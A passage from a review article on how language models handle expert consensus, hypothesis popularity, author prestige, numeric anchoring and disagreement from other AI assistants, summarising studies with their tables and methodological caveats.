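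The models matched the economists' most common answer between 45.2% of the time (Grok 4.1) and 64.6% (Gemini 3.0 Flash). Individual economists matched their panel's most common answer 52.4% of the time on average, and 13 of the 15 models did so more often. A model that sensibly combined many economists' views would do the same, so this result shows that most models agree with the consensus more than a typical economist does, but does not show that they give it too much weight. Nobody has scored the statements against what later happened in the economy, and many of them concern policy choices that no outcome could settle.

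Some of the agreement may also come from recall, because the poll results are online. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error jumped by 0.21 points on the five-point scale for polls published just after its knowledge cutoff. Claude 3 Haiku's error showed no such jump.

The models used the five answers very differently from the economists. The middle column leaves out the 17.9% of cases in which an economist gave no opinion, an option the models did not have.

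| Answer | Economists | Economists who gave an opinion | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly Agree | 13.1% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly Disagree | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% |

The near absence of "Strongly Agree" from the models' answers is only weak evidence that they underweight consensus. The economists' 13.1% is a share of individual votes, so if 13% strongly agreed and 33% agreed with each statement, a model that always copied the most common answer would never choose "Strongly Agree". Gürdal and Torul suggest, but did not test, that post-training suppresses strong opinions. A general reluctance to take extreme positions should have made "Strongly Disagree" rare too, but the models chose it almost as often as the economists did. The models also answered "Uncertain" less often than the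 economists and rated their confidence higher, at an average of 7.5 out of 10 against 5.8.

To look for conviction behind the mild votes, Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a sample justification for each of the five answers to every statement. They then measured which samples each model's own justification resembled most. On this measure, "Agree" received 24.2% of the weight and "Strongly Agree" 22.3%, which they interpreted as hidden conviction. But people who agree and people who strongly agree often give the same reasons, and we would expect a nearly even split if the method can't tell them apart. Scored this way, the models also matched the economists' most common answer much less often, between 28.5% and 38.3% of the time.

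Models came closest to the economists on settled questions, such as those about textbook trade theory. Their errors grew as the economists' votes spread out and as more economists answered "Uncertain". Models also did worse on recent polls, but controlling for this disagreement removed about three-quarters of that trend.

"Error" has an odd meaning on a disputed question. If economists split 40%, 30% and 30% between three answers, an economist picked at random has only a 40% chance of giving the most common one, and a model that gives a different one may well be right.

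The confidence ratings are more informative, because a split among experts is usually a reason to be less sure. For each one-point increase in the standard deviation of the economists' votes, on a five-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by about 2.5 points out of 10, and Grok 4.1's by only 0.7. Like the first regression above, this analysis measures how a model responds to expert opinion. But it includes no measure of the evidence and no second regression on outcomes, so it can't show how much confidence should have fallen.

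The models also agreed with each other. On the most disputed third of the questions, two models gave the same answer 61.0% of the time, compared with 31.2% for two economists. Some of this gap arises because the models concentrate on fewer answers. Two answers drawn at random from the models' overall mix would match about 44% of the time, compared with about 28% for the economists' mix. The rest of the gap suggests that models share leanings on these questions. Experts have no consensus on them, so these leanings are not a case of giving consensus too much weight.

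Another result does look like deference to the majority. For each extra point of confidence an economist reported, a model was on average 1.85 percentage points less likely to give the same answer. Gürdal and Torul attribute this to the most confident economists holding minority views more often. Whether models should give those economists' views more weight depends on how often confident dissenters are right, which the polls don't record.

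### Disputed claims stated flatly

If a model presents a disputed claim as plain fact, it gives too little weight to the experts on the other side. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, built an automated audit at Google DeepMind that can search for this behaviour. An auditing model proposes a type of disputed question, such as what causes inflammation or why a civilisation collapsed. A separate call to the auditing model writes 20 questions of that type, which the audit puts to the model under test. A program counts the answers that contain no hedging words, and a statistical test checks whether their share exceeds 33%. The audit can retest promising topics with new questions, and it controls the expected share of false alarms among its reported findings.

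The audit tested GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. It reported about 12 topics per run on which the model often gave unhedged answers, and nearly all of them passed a check with 100 fresh questions. Asking GPT-4o mini to describe its own habits worked far worse, producing 7.5 claims per run, of which on average fewer than one passed the same check.

The audit therefore shows that such topics exist, at least for this model, but not how common they are, because the auditor deliberately searches for them. The 33% threshold is also a judgement, based on the assumption that a well-calibrated model would hedge at least 67% of the time on disputed topics. Counting hedging words is a crude measure too, because an answer can describe two rival theories fairly without using any of the listed words. A flat answer to the sample question of whether seed oils cause systemic inflammation could omit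 a real dispute or fairly reflect the evidence, and counting hedging words doesn't distinguish the two.

Cautious wording is just as ambiguous. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out that weakening a claim may correct an exaggeration or introduce a doubt that the source never raised. Wording can also change when the evidence hasn't. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), some small open models assert the consensus on climate change more strongly to a sceptical user.

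A model's hedging words are hard to convert into probabilities. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that most models' hedges are poorly calibrated unless the prompt or extra training improves them, and that people could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean either 30% or 70% confidence. A test of whether models give expert consensus too much weight should therefore ask them for probabilities.

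### Missing what specialists know

Models can also go wrong because they lack something that specialists take for granted. Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, had 12 experts on high-temperature superconductivity write 67 questions and grade the answers of six AI systems without knowing which system had written which. One criterion was whether an answer presented several viewpoints where the field disagrees. For a question about the evidence behind one theory, the experts listed ten findings that a full answer should include, and even the best answers mentioned only a few. The two systems that worked from a library of selected papers did better overall than the four that relied on their training and web searches. (All six are old by now, and include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.)

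In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026), the sociologist Harry Collins, who has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, tested whether models would identify errors in a prompt. He told them that the LIGO observatory had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling together, and asked them to write up the result for a physics journal. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models identified this problem. None pointed out that LIGO could not have detected the pair, because such a heavy black hole produces waves at too low a frequency.

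The prompt presented the discovery as fact, so the models may have failed to challenge it even where they knew the relevant physics. Still, a specialist would have questioned it from the first line. Collins and colleagues argue that such judgement comes from years of conversation with other specialists, and that models have no access to it because they learn from text. If they're right, surveys and paper counts would miss this gap in the models' judgement, because nobody polls physicists on what they all take for granted.

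The models did much better on ordinary questions. Two physicists marked ChatGPT 5.1's answers to eleven basic questions about gravitational waves and the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. Their marks ranged from 6 to 10 out of 10. Collins and colleagues also set up two altered versions of ChatGPT. They gave each one ten papers from viXra, a website for fringe physics, and told it to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. The altered version never scored above 2 on gravitational waves, and most of the marks on the fine-structure constant were 0.

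That result shows how easily someone who configures a model can make it stop agreeing with experts. It doesn't show that the ordinary version gives experts too little weight, since the altered versions were following instructions. The ordinary version's high scores don't show that it gives experts too much weight either, because most of the questions have well-established answers.

One of them, however, is open: whether a deeper law of physics could explain the fine-structure constant. The physicists answered that we don't know yet. ChatGPT 5.1 also answered that nobody has explained it, but added that it could likely be derived from a deeper theory such as grand unification or string theory. One physicist gave this answer 6 out of 10 and the other gave it 10. The model went further than the experts here, and it favoured famous theories rather than a consensus, but a single answer can't establish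 a tendency.

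## Do models prefer hypotheses that are already popular?

ChatGPT's answer about the fine-structure constant favoured grand unification and string theory, which physicists have written about for decades. Popularity bias could explain this answer, but so could a fair reading of the evidence.

### How popularity could affect an answer

Suppose two rival explanations of a disease each rest on four equally good experiments, but researchers have published 900 papers about one and 100 about the other. If a model trains on all of these papers, the popular explanation appears about nine times as often in its training data. This imbalance probably matters most for open-ended questions, where the model must generate the candidate explanations itself and may never mention the less popular one.

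Citations can widen the gap. If every paper cites the four experiments behind the explanation it favours, the popular explanation's experiments get nine times as many citations even if they are no better. A model that treats citations as a sign of quality will then rate them higher.

Search can also bias a model towards the popular explanation if the model looks up papers before it answers. If nine in ten papers are about that explanation, a search that returns ten papers in the same proportion will include only one about the rival, and ranking the results by citations may exclude that one too. The model then reads little or nothing about the rival and may mistake that for a lack of support.

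### Telling popularity from merit

To find rival hypotheses with similar evidence but unequal literatures, a researcher could have specialists list the independent experiments behind each one, without seeing how many papers discuss it, and estimate the log-odds those experiments justify. The researcher then asks a model many times which hypothesis in each pair is more likely to be true, in both orders, and fits

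log-odds of choosing A = k × ln(n_A/n_B) + g × (e_A − e_B)

Here n is the number of papers about a hypothesis and e is the specialists' estimate. This is an illustration, like the regressions in the previous section. A model without popularity bias has a k of about zero. If k is 0.3 and A has nine times as many papers as B, the model chooses A 66% of the time even when the evidence for both is equal.

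One objection is that the number of papers on a hypothesis may carry information that the specialists missed. Researchers sometimes abandon a hypothesis after unpublished experiments fail, and a model would then be partly right to distrust it. Checking which hypotheses later held up would help separate bias from justified distrust, as would experiments that change only how popular a hypothesis appears.

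### Which papers models recommend

Such experiments are easier with papers than with hypotheses, because anyone can count a paper's citations. In *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), Algaba and colleagues found that models asked to write reference lists strongly favour recent, highly cited papers from prestigious journals and conferences. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) tested Claude, ChatGPT and GLM on fields such as machine learning, and also found a preference for highly cited papers. But the recommended papers had fewer citations than the fields' real key papers, so whether models favour highly cited papers depends partly on what their recommendations are compared with. The models also preferred papers that develop existing work to ones that disrupt it.

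Neither result shows that models respond to the citations themselves, since highly cited papers may simply be more useful. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, tested this by changing the labels on papers and leaving the titles and abstracts alone. They gave eight models 250 questions about computer science, each with ten candidate papers, and asked for the best one. The labels showed where each paper had appeared, its citations, and its authors' affiliations and h-indices. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.)

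In one condition, the researchers swapped the labels of high- and low-tier papers. In another, they gave mid-tier papers inflated labels. The table shows how often the models picked papers from each tier.

| Original tier | Picks with true labels | Picks with swapped labels | Picks with inflated labels | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 52.1% | 32.5% | 49.1% | 30% |
| Middle | 20.8% | 29.0% | 22.8% | 30% |
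| Low | 11.8% | 20.2% | 12.0% | 20% |
| Emerging (2024–2026) | 15.3% | 18.3% | 16.1% | 20% |

With true labels, the models picked a given top-tier paper about three times as often as a given low-tier one. After the label swap, they picked the two about equally often. If the swap fully reversed the labels, then labels and content contributed about equally to the top-tier papers' original advantage.

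Swapping labels changed 39.2% of picks. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because the models ran at default settings, where the same prompt can produce different answers. Only 40.9% of the changed picks went to a paper with higher authority. When the labels were inflated instead, 68.2% of the changed picks went to a paper with higher authority, but mid-tier papers gained only two percentage points. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the inflated papers slightly less often than expected by chance. They also changed the fewest picks after the swap, at 22.4% and 24.8%, compared with 63.2% for the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

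In a pilot with three small models, Jinadu and colleagues estimated that author h-indices carried 48% of the weight, the journal or conference 35%, citations 14% and affiliation 3%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models prefer prestige than that they prefer much-cited work. Acceptance by a selective conference is also some evidence of quality, but the models were asked which paper best addressed the question, and that should depend mainly on content.

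Telling the models to ignore prestige and judge only the abstract cut the share of changed picks from 44.2% to 31.4%. Mentions of prestige in their explanations fell more, from 31.6% to 7.6%, so a model's stated reasons don't reliably show whether labels influenced it. A milder instruction instead raised the share of changed picks by 3.9 points in the three most advanced models.

### Famous names on the same abstract

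Well-known researchers often work on well-known hypotheses, so a model that favours famous authors could indirectly favour popular ideas. In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) had four models score 1,000 abstracts from five fields on ten criteria, such as clarity and originality. The models then scored the same abstracts with a famous researcher from the field named as first author. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B tended to give higher scores with the famous name, although Llama 3 70B did not in computer science or economics.

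In two further experiments, Sajeva and Merialdo added an invented CV to each of 500 abstracts. Impressive CVs affected scores less than unimpressive CVs or famous names did. Unimpressive CVs lowered scores more consistently than famous names raised them. The smallest model was the least affected overall, perhaps because it had less information about researchers and institutions.

The design probably exaggerates these effects. Many abstracts already had top marks, so the detailed analysis covers only the lowest-scoring tenth when looking for increases and the highest-scoring tenth when looking for decreases. Any change to a prompt can shift scores unpredictably, and abstracts selected for low scores will then tend to move up. The models gave identical scores when rerun on the same prompt, but their scores could still shift unpredictably when the prompt changes. The famous-name experiment also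 compared a famous name with no name, so part of the effect could come from adding any name. Comparing famous with obscure names on all the abstracts would fix both problems.

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment on whole peer reviews in *Justice in Judgment*. They changed authors' details in papers that models reviewed, and found that the models strongly favoured highly ranked institutions. An author's seniority or publication record could change the decision on a borderline paper. These preferences were stronger in the probabilities the models gave to each possible rating than in the ratings themselves, so looking only at final scores may miss some of the bias.

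This seems to conflict with the tiny weight that affiliation had in the recommendation experiment. One possible explanation is that a paper under review has no journal or citations yet, which leaves the institution as one of the few signs of standing. Names and institutions tell a model who proposed an idea, though, and only indirectly how popular the idea is. (Expert labels on a source that disagrees with the model are a separate test, covered in the next section.)

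### What models propose when scientists supply the puzzle

Researchers can study hypotheses directly by giving models real scientific puzzles and comparing their ideas with those of the scientists who worked on them. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, first posted in June as *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They started with 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted the puzzle, the background and the scientists' hypotheses from each preprint. A filter then discarded puzzles and backgrounds that came too close to revealing those hypotheses.

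They then asked 26 models to propose hypotheses from each paper's puzzle and background alone, as many as the paper itself had stated. Authors received five of the models' hypotheses for their own paper and rated each from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue it. About 6% of those who received an invitation (6,749 scientists) took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Respondents resembled non-respondents in age, publications, citations and earlier work with AI, but may have differed in their attitudes to it. All respondents knew the hypotheses came from AI.

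Bao and colleagues compared ideas by converting each hypothesis into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar hypotheses lie close together. Ideas from non-reasoning models, which answer without working through the problem first, clustered tightly even when the models came from different companies. Ideas from reasoning models were more varied, about 1.7 times as spread out on one measure, and did not differ significantly in diversity from the authors' ideas. All 26 models are well behind current ones.

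Clustering shows that different models give similar answers to the same puzzle, which is a sign of narrowness, but it doesn't show that they prefer popular hypotheses. The study did not count the earlier papers on each proposal, which would show whether the clustered hypotheses were already popular. The prompt also asked for hypotheses that had not appeared in the literature, so the models could have converged on an idea that nobody had published.

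### Hypotheses that nothing happens

A null hypothesis is a claim that there is no effect, for example that changing people's social media feeds for six months does not alter how they feel about the opposing party. Such a claim often challenges a popular belief that the effect exists. Bao and colleagues counted only null hypotheses that were actual predictions, and left out the formal "no difference" hypothesis that accompanies most statistical tests.

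Models rarely proposed a null hypothesis unprompted. In a sample of 10,000 papers, 1.03% proposed one, while the rate for models ranged from 0.01% for OpenAI's o1 to 0.33% for Llama 3.1 8B. For 90.6% of the papers that proposed a null, none of the models did. Giving models the paper's introduction did not reliably help, and a system that searched the web proposed a null in only 0.01% of cases.

The human rate is only 1%, so small errors matter. The program that identifies nulls made about five mistakes per 1,000 test examples. It flagged only one of o1's 10,000 responses, so false alarms must be rare in that model's text, but they could account for part of the human rate.

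The prompt may explain some of the gap, because it asked for "publishable, novel" hypotheses, and journals publish null results less readily. The authors may also have had preliminary results that pointed to a null, and the models did not have access to those results. Post-training is a less convincing explanation, because it was associated with 71% and 91% fewer nulls in two families of small models but 3% more in a third.

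### The scientists' own preferences

Scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more probable and more feasible but less novel, so their ratings are not a neutral standard. They were also more willing to pursue these hypotheses. After accounting for their ratings, willingness was about 0.13 points higher for each 0.1 increase in similarity, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Willingness was 0.31 points higher for each extra point of rated probability, compared with 0.12 for each extra point of rated novelty.

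Some of this may be good judgement, because the researchers had already studied their own hypotheses and may have had evidence that similar ones were true. But being more willing to pursue an idea that is no more probable, feasible or novel is harder to defend on the evidence, and may just reflect the researcher's interests and equipment. Senior scientists were also less willing than junior ones to pursue the models' ideas, although they rated the ideas no lower. Nobody has tested the ideas in experiments, so a model that agrees with these ratings could still be wrong.

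### What retrieval, personas and training changed

Bao and colleagues also had models rate the hypotheses. The system that searched the web before rating matched the scientists most closely, but no correlation exceeded 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Persona prompts showed a model a scientist's own ideas and asked it to judge from that scientist's point of view. This helped in most settings, but the gain was not significant for the system with web search, and accuracy on novelty fell.

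Without personas, two models also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave the AI hypotheses 6.67 and the authors' 4.36. The scientists did not rate their own hypotheses, so this gap cannot be compared with human ratings.

Training made more difference. The researchers trained a mid-sized open model on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently, then tested it on new pairs. The table compares how often various judges picked the hypothesis the scientist had rated higher. Random guessing would be right half the time.

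| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ready-made model for predicting preferences | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Web-search system, rating each hypothesis separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| Web-search system, comparing the pair directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Model trained on ratings from all fields (range across fields) | 62–63% | 57–66% | 64–68% |
| Model trained and tested on biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |

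The gain is large compared with separate ratings, which score badly partly because the system often gives both hypotheses the same mark. The model trained on all fields was only a few points better on most measures than asking the web-search system which hypothesis is better. But direct comparisons are less stable and change when someone rewords the question.

The paper also notes that its trained models beat the 61% agreement between conference reviewers. The comparison is loose, because the 61% measures agreement between different people judging whole papers, whereas the trained model predicted the ratings of a single scientist whose own ideas it could see. It could therefore have scored well partly by learning that scientists rate ideas close to their own as probable but not novel. Such training may pass on a preference for familiar ideas, much as training on citations can. The training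 changed how a model judges ideas, but the study did not test whether it would also change which ideas a model proposes.

### Did ChatGPT change what scientists report?

If scientists take hypotheses from models that rarely propose nulls, claims of no effect might become rarer in the literature. Bao and colleagues looked for this in the abstracts of 38,863,847 papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. On average, about three-quarters of the abstracts contained no null statement. That share had been falling, but it rose in both fields after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, with a larger rise in medicine.

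They also tracked the papers' subjects. After 2022, the average paper in each field moved away from its 2010 position more quickly. In medicine, the spread of papers around that average briefly grew and then shrank.

The timing is only weak evidence that ChatGPT had an effect. The analysis doesn't identify which authors used a language model, so it can only compare periods, and other things changed between them. For example, the surge of pandemic research was fading, which could have altered the mix of medical papers. The rise was larger in medicine, where more papers involve AI, which suggests a dose-response pattern, but the comparison covers only two fields. The measure of AI involvement also includes papers about AI and papers that use older methods, and medicine already scored higher on it before ChatGPT existed.

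The gap in proposed nulls is also too small to explain much of a rise in the share of abstracts without a null statement. Only about 1% of surveyed authors had predicted a null, so if models had eliminated every such prediction, that share would have risen by only about one percentage point. Most null statements in abstracts must come from elsewhere, such as tests that found no significant effect. AI could have a larger effect only in another way, for instance by steering researchers towards questions with large datasets, where non-significant results are rarer.

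Timing could help separate these explanations. Most medical papers published in early 2023 came from studies that began before ChatGPT, so any effect on the choice of hypotheses should appear only after a delay. Changes in how scientists write abstracts could appear within months. To test the effect of editing, Bao and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019 without changing their content, and the rate of null statements did not change. This makes light editing an unlikely cause, but scientists may ask a model to write an abstract from their results, and the model may leave out findings of no effect.

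Bao and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and say that a causal claim would require knowing who used AI. One could compare papers by the same researchers with and without disclosed AI use, and check their abstracts against hypotheses registered before each study began. This would show whether the null results disappeared when the researchers chose their questions or when they wrote up their findings.

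## What besides evidence moves a model's answer?

A number from a slot machine, unlike a hypothesis's acceptance or popularity, carries no information, so it should not change a model's estimate. It is less clear how far a model should move when a person or another AI system contradicts it without giving a reason.

### The wheel experiment and the anchoring index

In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, having rigged it to stop at 10 or 65. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) recounts that people who saw 65 gave higher estimates. Their median was 45%, compared with 25% for people who saw 10.

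Researchers often express the strength of this effect as an anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies of people usually find values between 0.4 and 0.6. Even a lower value can matter. In the earlier example of a drug's success rate, a model with an index of 0.3 would give estimates 24 percentage points apart after seeing random anchors of 10 and 90.

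### How strongly models anchor

Huang and colleagues tested 11 models on 100 questions. They used the two-step pattern for 60 of the questions, asking, for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then how many it has. They opened the other 40 with an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine result, before asking something like how much a pelican weighs. They put each question to most models 100 times per condition. The table shows seven of the models.

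| Model | Index, two-step questions | Two-step questions anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 63.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% |

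Larger models and reasoning models generally anchored less, and the best of them fell below the human range. But the scoring probably exaggerates the gap. Answers to a question counted as anchored if adding an irrelevant number changed them significantly and by more than 20% on average, whether or not they moved towards that number. The average change was calculated by comparing single answers in pairs, so a small model whose answers vary a lot anyway could exceed 20% more easily.

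The two-step questions are also imperfect because the anchor may be relevant. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords seems to think 2,500 is a plausible number. The strongest models largely ignored numbers from slot machines but still shifted their answers on about a third of the two-step questions, as we would expect if they were partly treating the anchor as evidence.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) separated the effect of informative numbers from that of irrelevant ones by presenting the same numbers either as the output of a random-number generator or as figures from a reliable reference source. These anchors were 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average anchoring indices for the random numbers, and a formal test found no significant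 anchoring for Sonnet 5.5. But GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash had recalled so many of the answers in a trial run that Jhang dropped their formal anchoring tests. A model that can recall the boiling point of a metal doesn't need an anchor to estimate it, so its resistance shows little about how anchors affect it on questions it can't answer.

### Confidence, right or wrong

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, studied anchoring in several versions of Llama and Qwen. The more confident a model was, the less an irrelevant number moved its answer, and confident wrong answers moved as little as accurate ones.

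A well-calibrated model should be unsure about open questions, and that may make it more easily swayed by irrelevant numbers than an overconfident model. A researcher who picks the model with the lowest anchoring index could therefore end up with the one that is hardest to correct when it is wrong. It would be safer to compare anchoring between models with similar calibration.

### Where in the network the effect arises

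A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Researchers can copy the internal activity from one run into another to see which parts change the answer. Huang and colleagues did this with ten anchored questions in Llama 3.1 8B. The anchor mattered mostly in the early layers, which suggests that it affects the model's initial processing of the prompt more than later processing.

That pattern doesn't hold for every model. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They compared prompts containing a slot-machine number with matched prompts that had Xs in its place, and estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the difference. The important connections were in fairly early layers in Llama, but in the middle and later layers in Qwen.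 Within each model, low and high anchors shared about two-thirds of the most important connections, so one repair might work for both kinds of anchor.

A developer who removes anchoring from a base model would have to check for it again after post-training. In the Qwen base model, the top 5% of connections accounted for 92% of the effect of low anchors. The top 5% from the post-trained version accounted for only 29% of the effect in the base model.

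### What reasoning and repeated estimates do

Reasoning models did best in Huang and colleagues' tests of anchoring. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulated price negotiations and also found less anchoring in reasoning models, according to Jhang's review. Longer reasoning may not be the cause, because reasoning models often differ from others in size and training as well. A better test would vary the amount of reasoning within one model.

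*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether longer reasoning reduces bias in seven models, using 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Anchoring was the only bias that moved models in the same direction as people. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the size of the biases in any model. However, the range of reasoning lengths was limited. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of only 620 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning when it was allowed 8,192, and GPT-5.1 used just under 120 whatever the limit. The result is evidence against the idea that switching on reasoning removes bias, but it can't show what much longer reasoning would do.

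Asking models to restate every number in the prompt before answering may reduce anchoring. It did so in all five of Kraishan's anchoring scenarios, but with only five, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Other instructions increased anchoring in Huang and colleagues' tests of two small models. Telling the models to think carefully slightly raised the share of anchored questions, and giving Llama 3.1 8B helpful background facts raised that share from 34.7% to 50.5%.

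Repeated estimates might also help, since averaging several guesses by the same person can improve accuracy. Jhang asked models for five estimates with weights and took the weighted average. The index here used logarithms because the anchors were multiples of the true value. For the small model Qwen3 8B, the index for random numbers fell from 0.946 to 0.338. Since the high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, the high-anchor estimate fell from about 2.2 times the low-anchor estimate to about 1.3 times. For gpt-oss-120b, the index rose from 0.039 to 0.197. These averages are descriptive, but they don't support asking for several estimates as a general remedy. The five estimates also come from a single response, so an anchor can affect all of them.

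### A model's own earlier answer

A model's earlier answers can also act as an anchor. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) predicted that models would grow more confident as they built on their own answers over five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence instead fell by about 3 percentage points on average. Most of the drop came from open-ended questions, where its confidence fell from about 87% to 78%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change. On factual and technical questions, all three models' confidence started so close to 100% that it had little room to rise.

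A model may still start out too confident in an answer it has just written. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, 2026) reports that presenting the answer as if the user had written it, and then asking the model how likely it is to be right, improved calibration by up to 26%. Researchers who want a probability for a scientific claim could do the same, or ask for the probability in a fresh conversation.

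### From trivia to science

None of these anchoring experiments used an open scientific question. Trivia questions are convenient because they have known answers, but strong models can resist the anchor by recalling those answers. In price negotiations, moving towards an opening offer can be sensible, because the offer is evidence of what the bidder will accept.

Scientific prompts are full of numbers, and most of them are relevant to some degree. An effect size from an earlier trial, for example, should influence a forecast for the next one. The experiments therefore support a narrow conclusion, that numbers with no bearing on the question can shift the estimates of many models, particularly weaker or less certain ones. How much they shift a current model's probability for a disputed hypothesis is unknown. It would be easy to find out by adding random numbers to the amyloid questions described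 earlier. (The order in which experimental results appear can matter as well, as the next section explains.)

### When another assistant disagrees

AI systems increasingly check each other's work, so a model often has to decide whether to change an answer that another system disputes. Tang and Lin (2026) studied such decisions in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, using 1,989 yes-or-no questions: 890 from medicine, 299 from science and 800 about contracts. They gave the models an excerpt meant to settle each question and told them to use only that excerpt.

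After a model answered, the researchers continued from that answer in three separate ways. In the first, they only asked the model to reconsider. In the second, they also said that another assistant had given the opposite answer. In the third, they also described that assistant as specialised in the field. The other assistant gave no reasons, so the evidence was the same in all three.

Whether reconsidering helps depends on which answers the model changes. Let a be the share of initial answers that are right, h the share of right answers the model reverses, and b the share of wrong answers it reverses. With yes-or-no questions, reversing a wrong answer always corrects it. Accuracy therefore gains (1 − a)b and loses ah:

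change in accuracy = (1 − a)b − ah

This is positive only if the model reverses wrong answers more than a/(1 − a) times as often as right ones, that is, if b/h > a/(1 − a).

If a model answers 100 questions with 90% accuracy, it gets 90 right and 10 wrong. If it then reverses 10% of the right answers, it loses nine. To break even, it must also correct nine of the ten wrong ones, so it has to be nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. If it reverses 20% of the right answers, it loses 18, and correcting all ten mistakes would not make up for that.

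The table shows how the models responded when told that a specialised assistant disagreed. The last four models are newer and answered only 250 questions, with somewhat different prompts, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of the first five.

| Model | Initial accuracy | Right answers reversed | Wrong answers reversed | Ratio | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
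| GPT-4o mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.2% | 12.6% | 22.2% | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.0% | 7.1% | 16.0% | 2.3 | 9.0 | −4.8 |
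| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.8% | 4.4% | 13.0% | 2.9 | 8.8 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |

Every model was more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a right one, but only Claude Opus 4.8 ended with more right answers than it started with. It gained just one, correcting four answers and spoiling three. When the researchers merely asked it to reconsider, it reversed right and wrong answers at the same rates as when they disagreed with it. Its gain therefore didn't depend on the disagreement, and the experiment doesn't show that it could recognise a good objection.

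### How much the expert label adds

The disagreement itself caused most of the harm. Compared with anonymous disagreement, the label raised GPT-4o mini's reversals by 6.9 percentage points and lowered its accuracy by 5.2 points. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's reversals by 2.6 points with no clear effect on accuracy, while Gemini 2.0 Flash reversed fewer answers and became more accurate. The number of reversals alone is therefore a poor measure of the harm.

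Tang and Lin's cleanest test attributed the same two-sentence argument to an anonymous assistant and to a specialised one, much as other researchers have put different authors' names on the same abstract. The specialist label raised the reversal rate by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points in three older models. In the four newer models, it raised the rate by 1.2 to 2.4 points, with an average of 2.0. None of the increases in the newer models was significant in its own exact test, but their average was clearly above zero.

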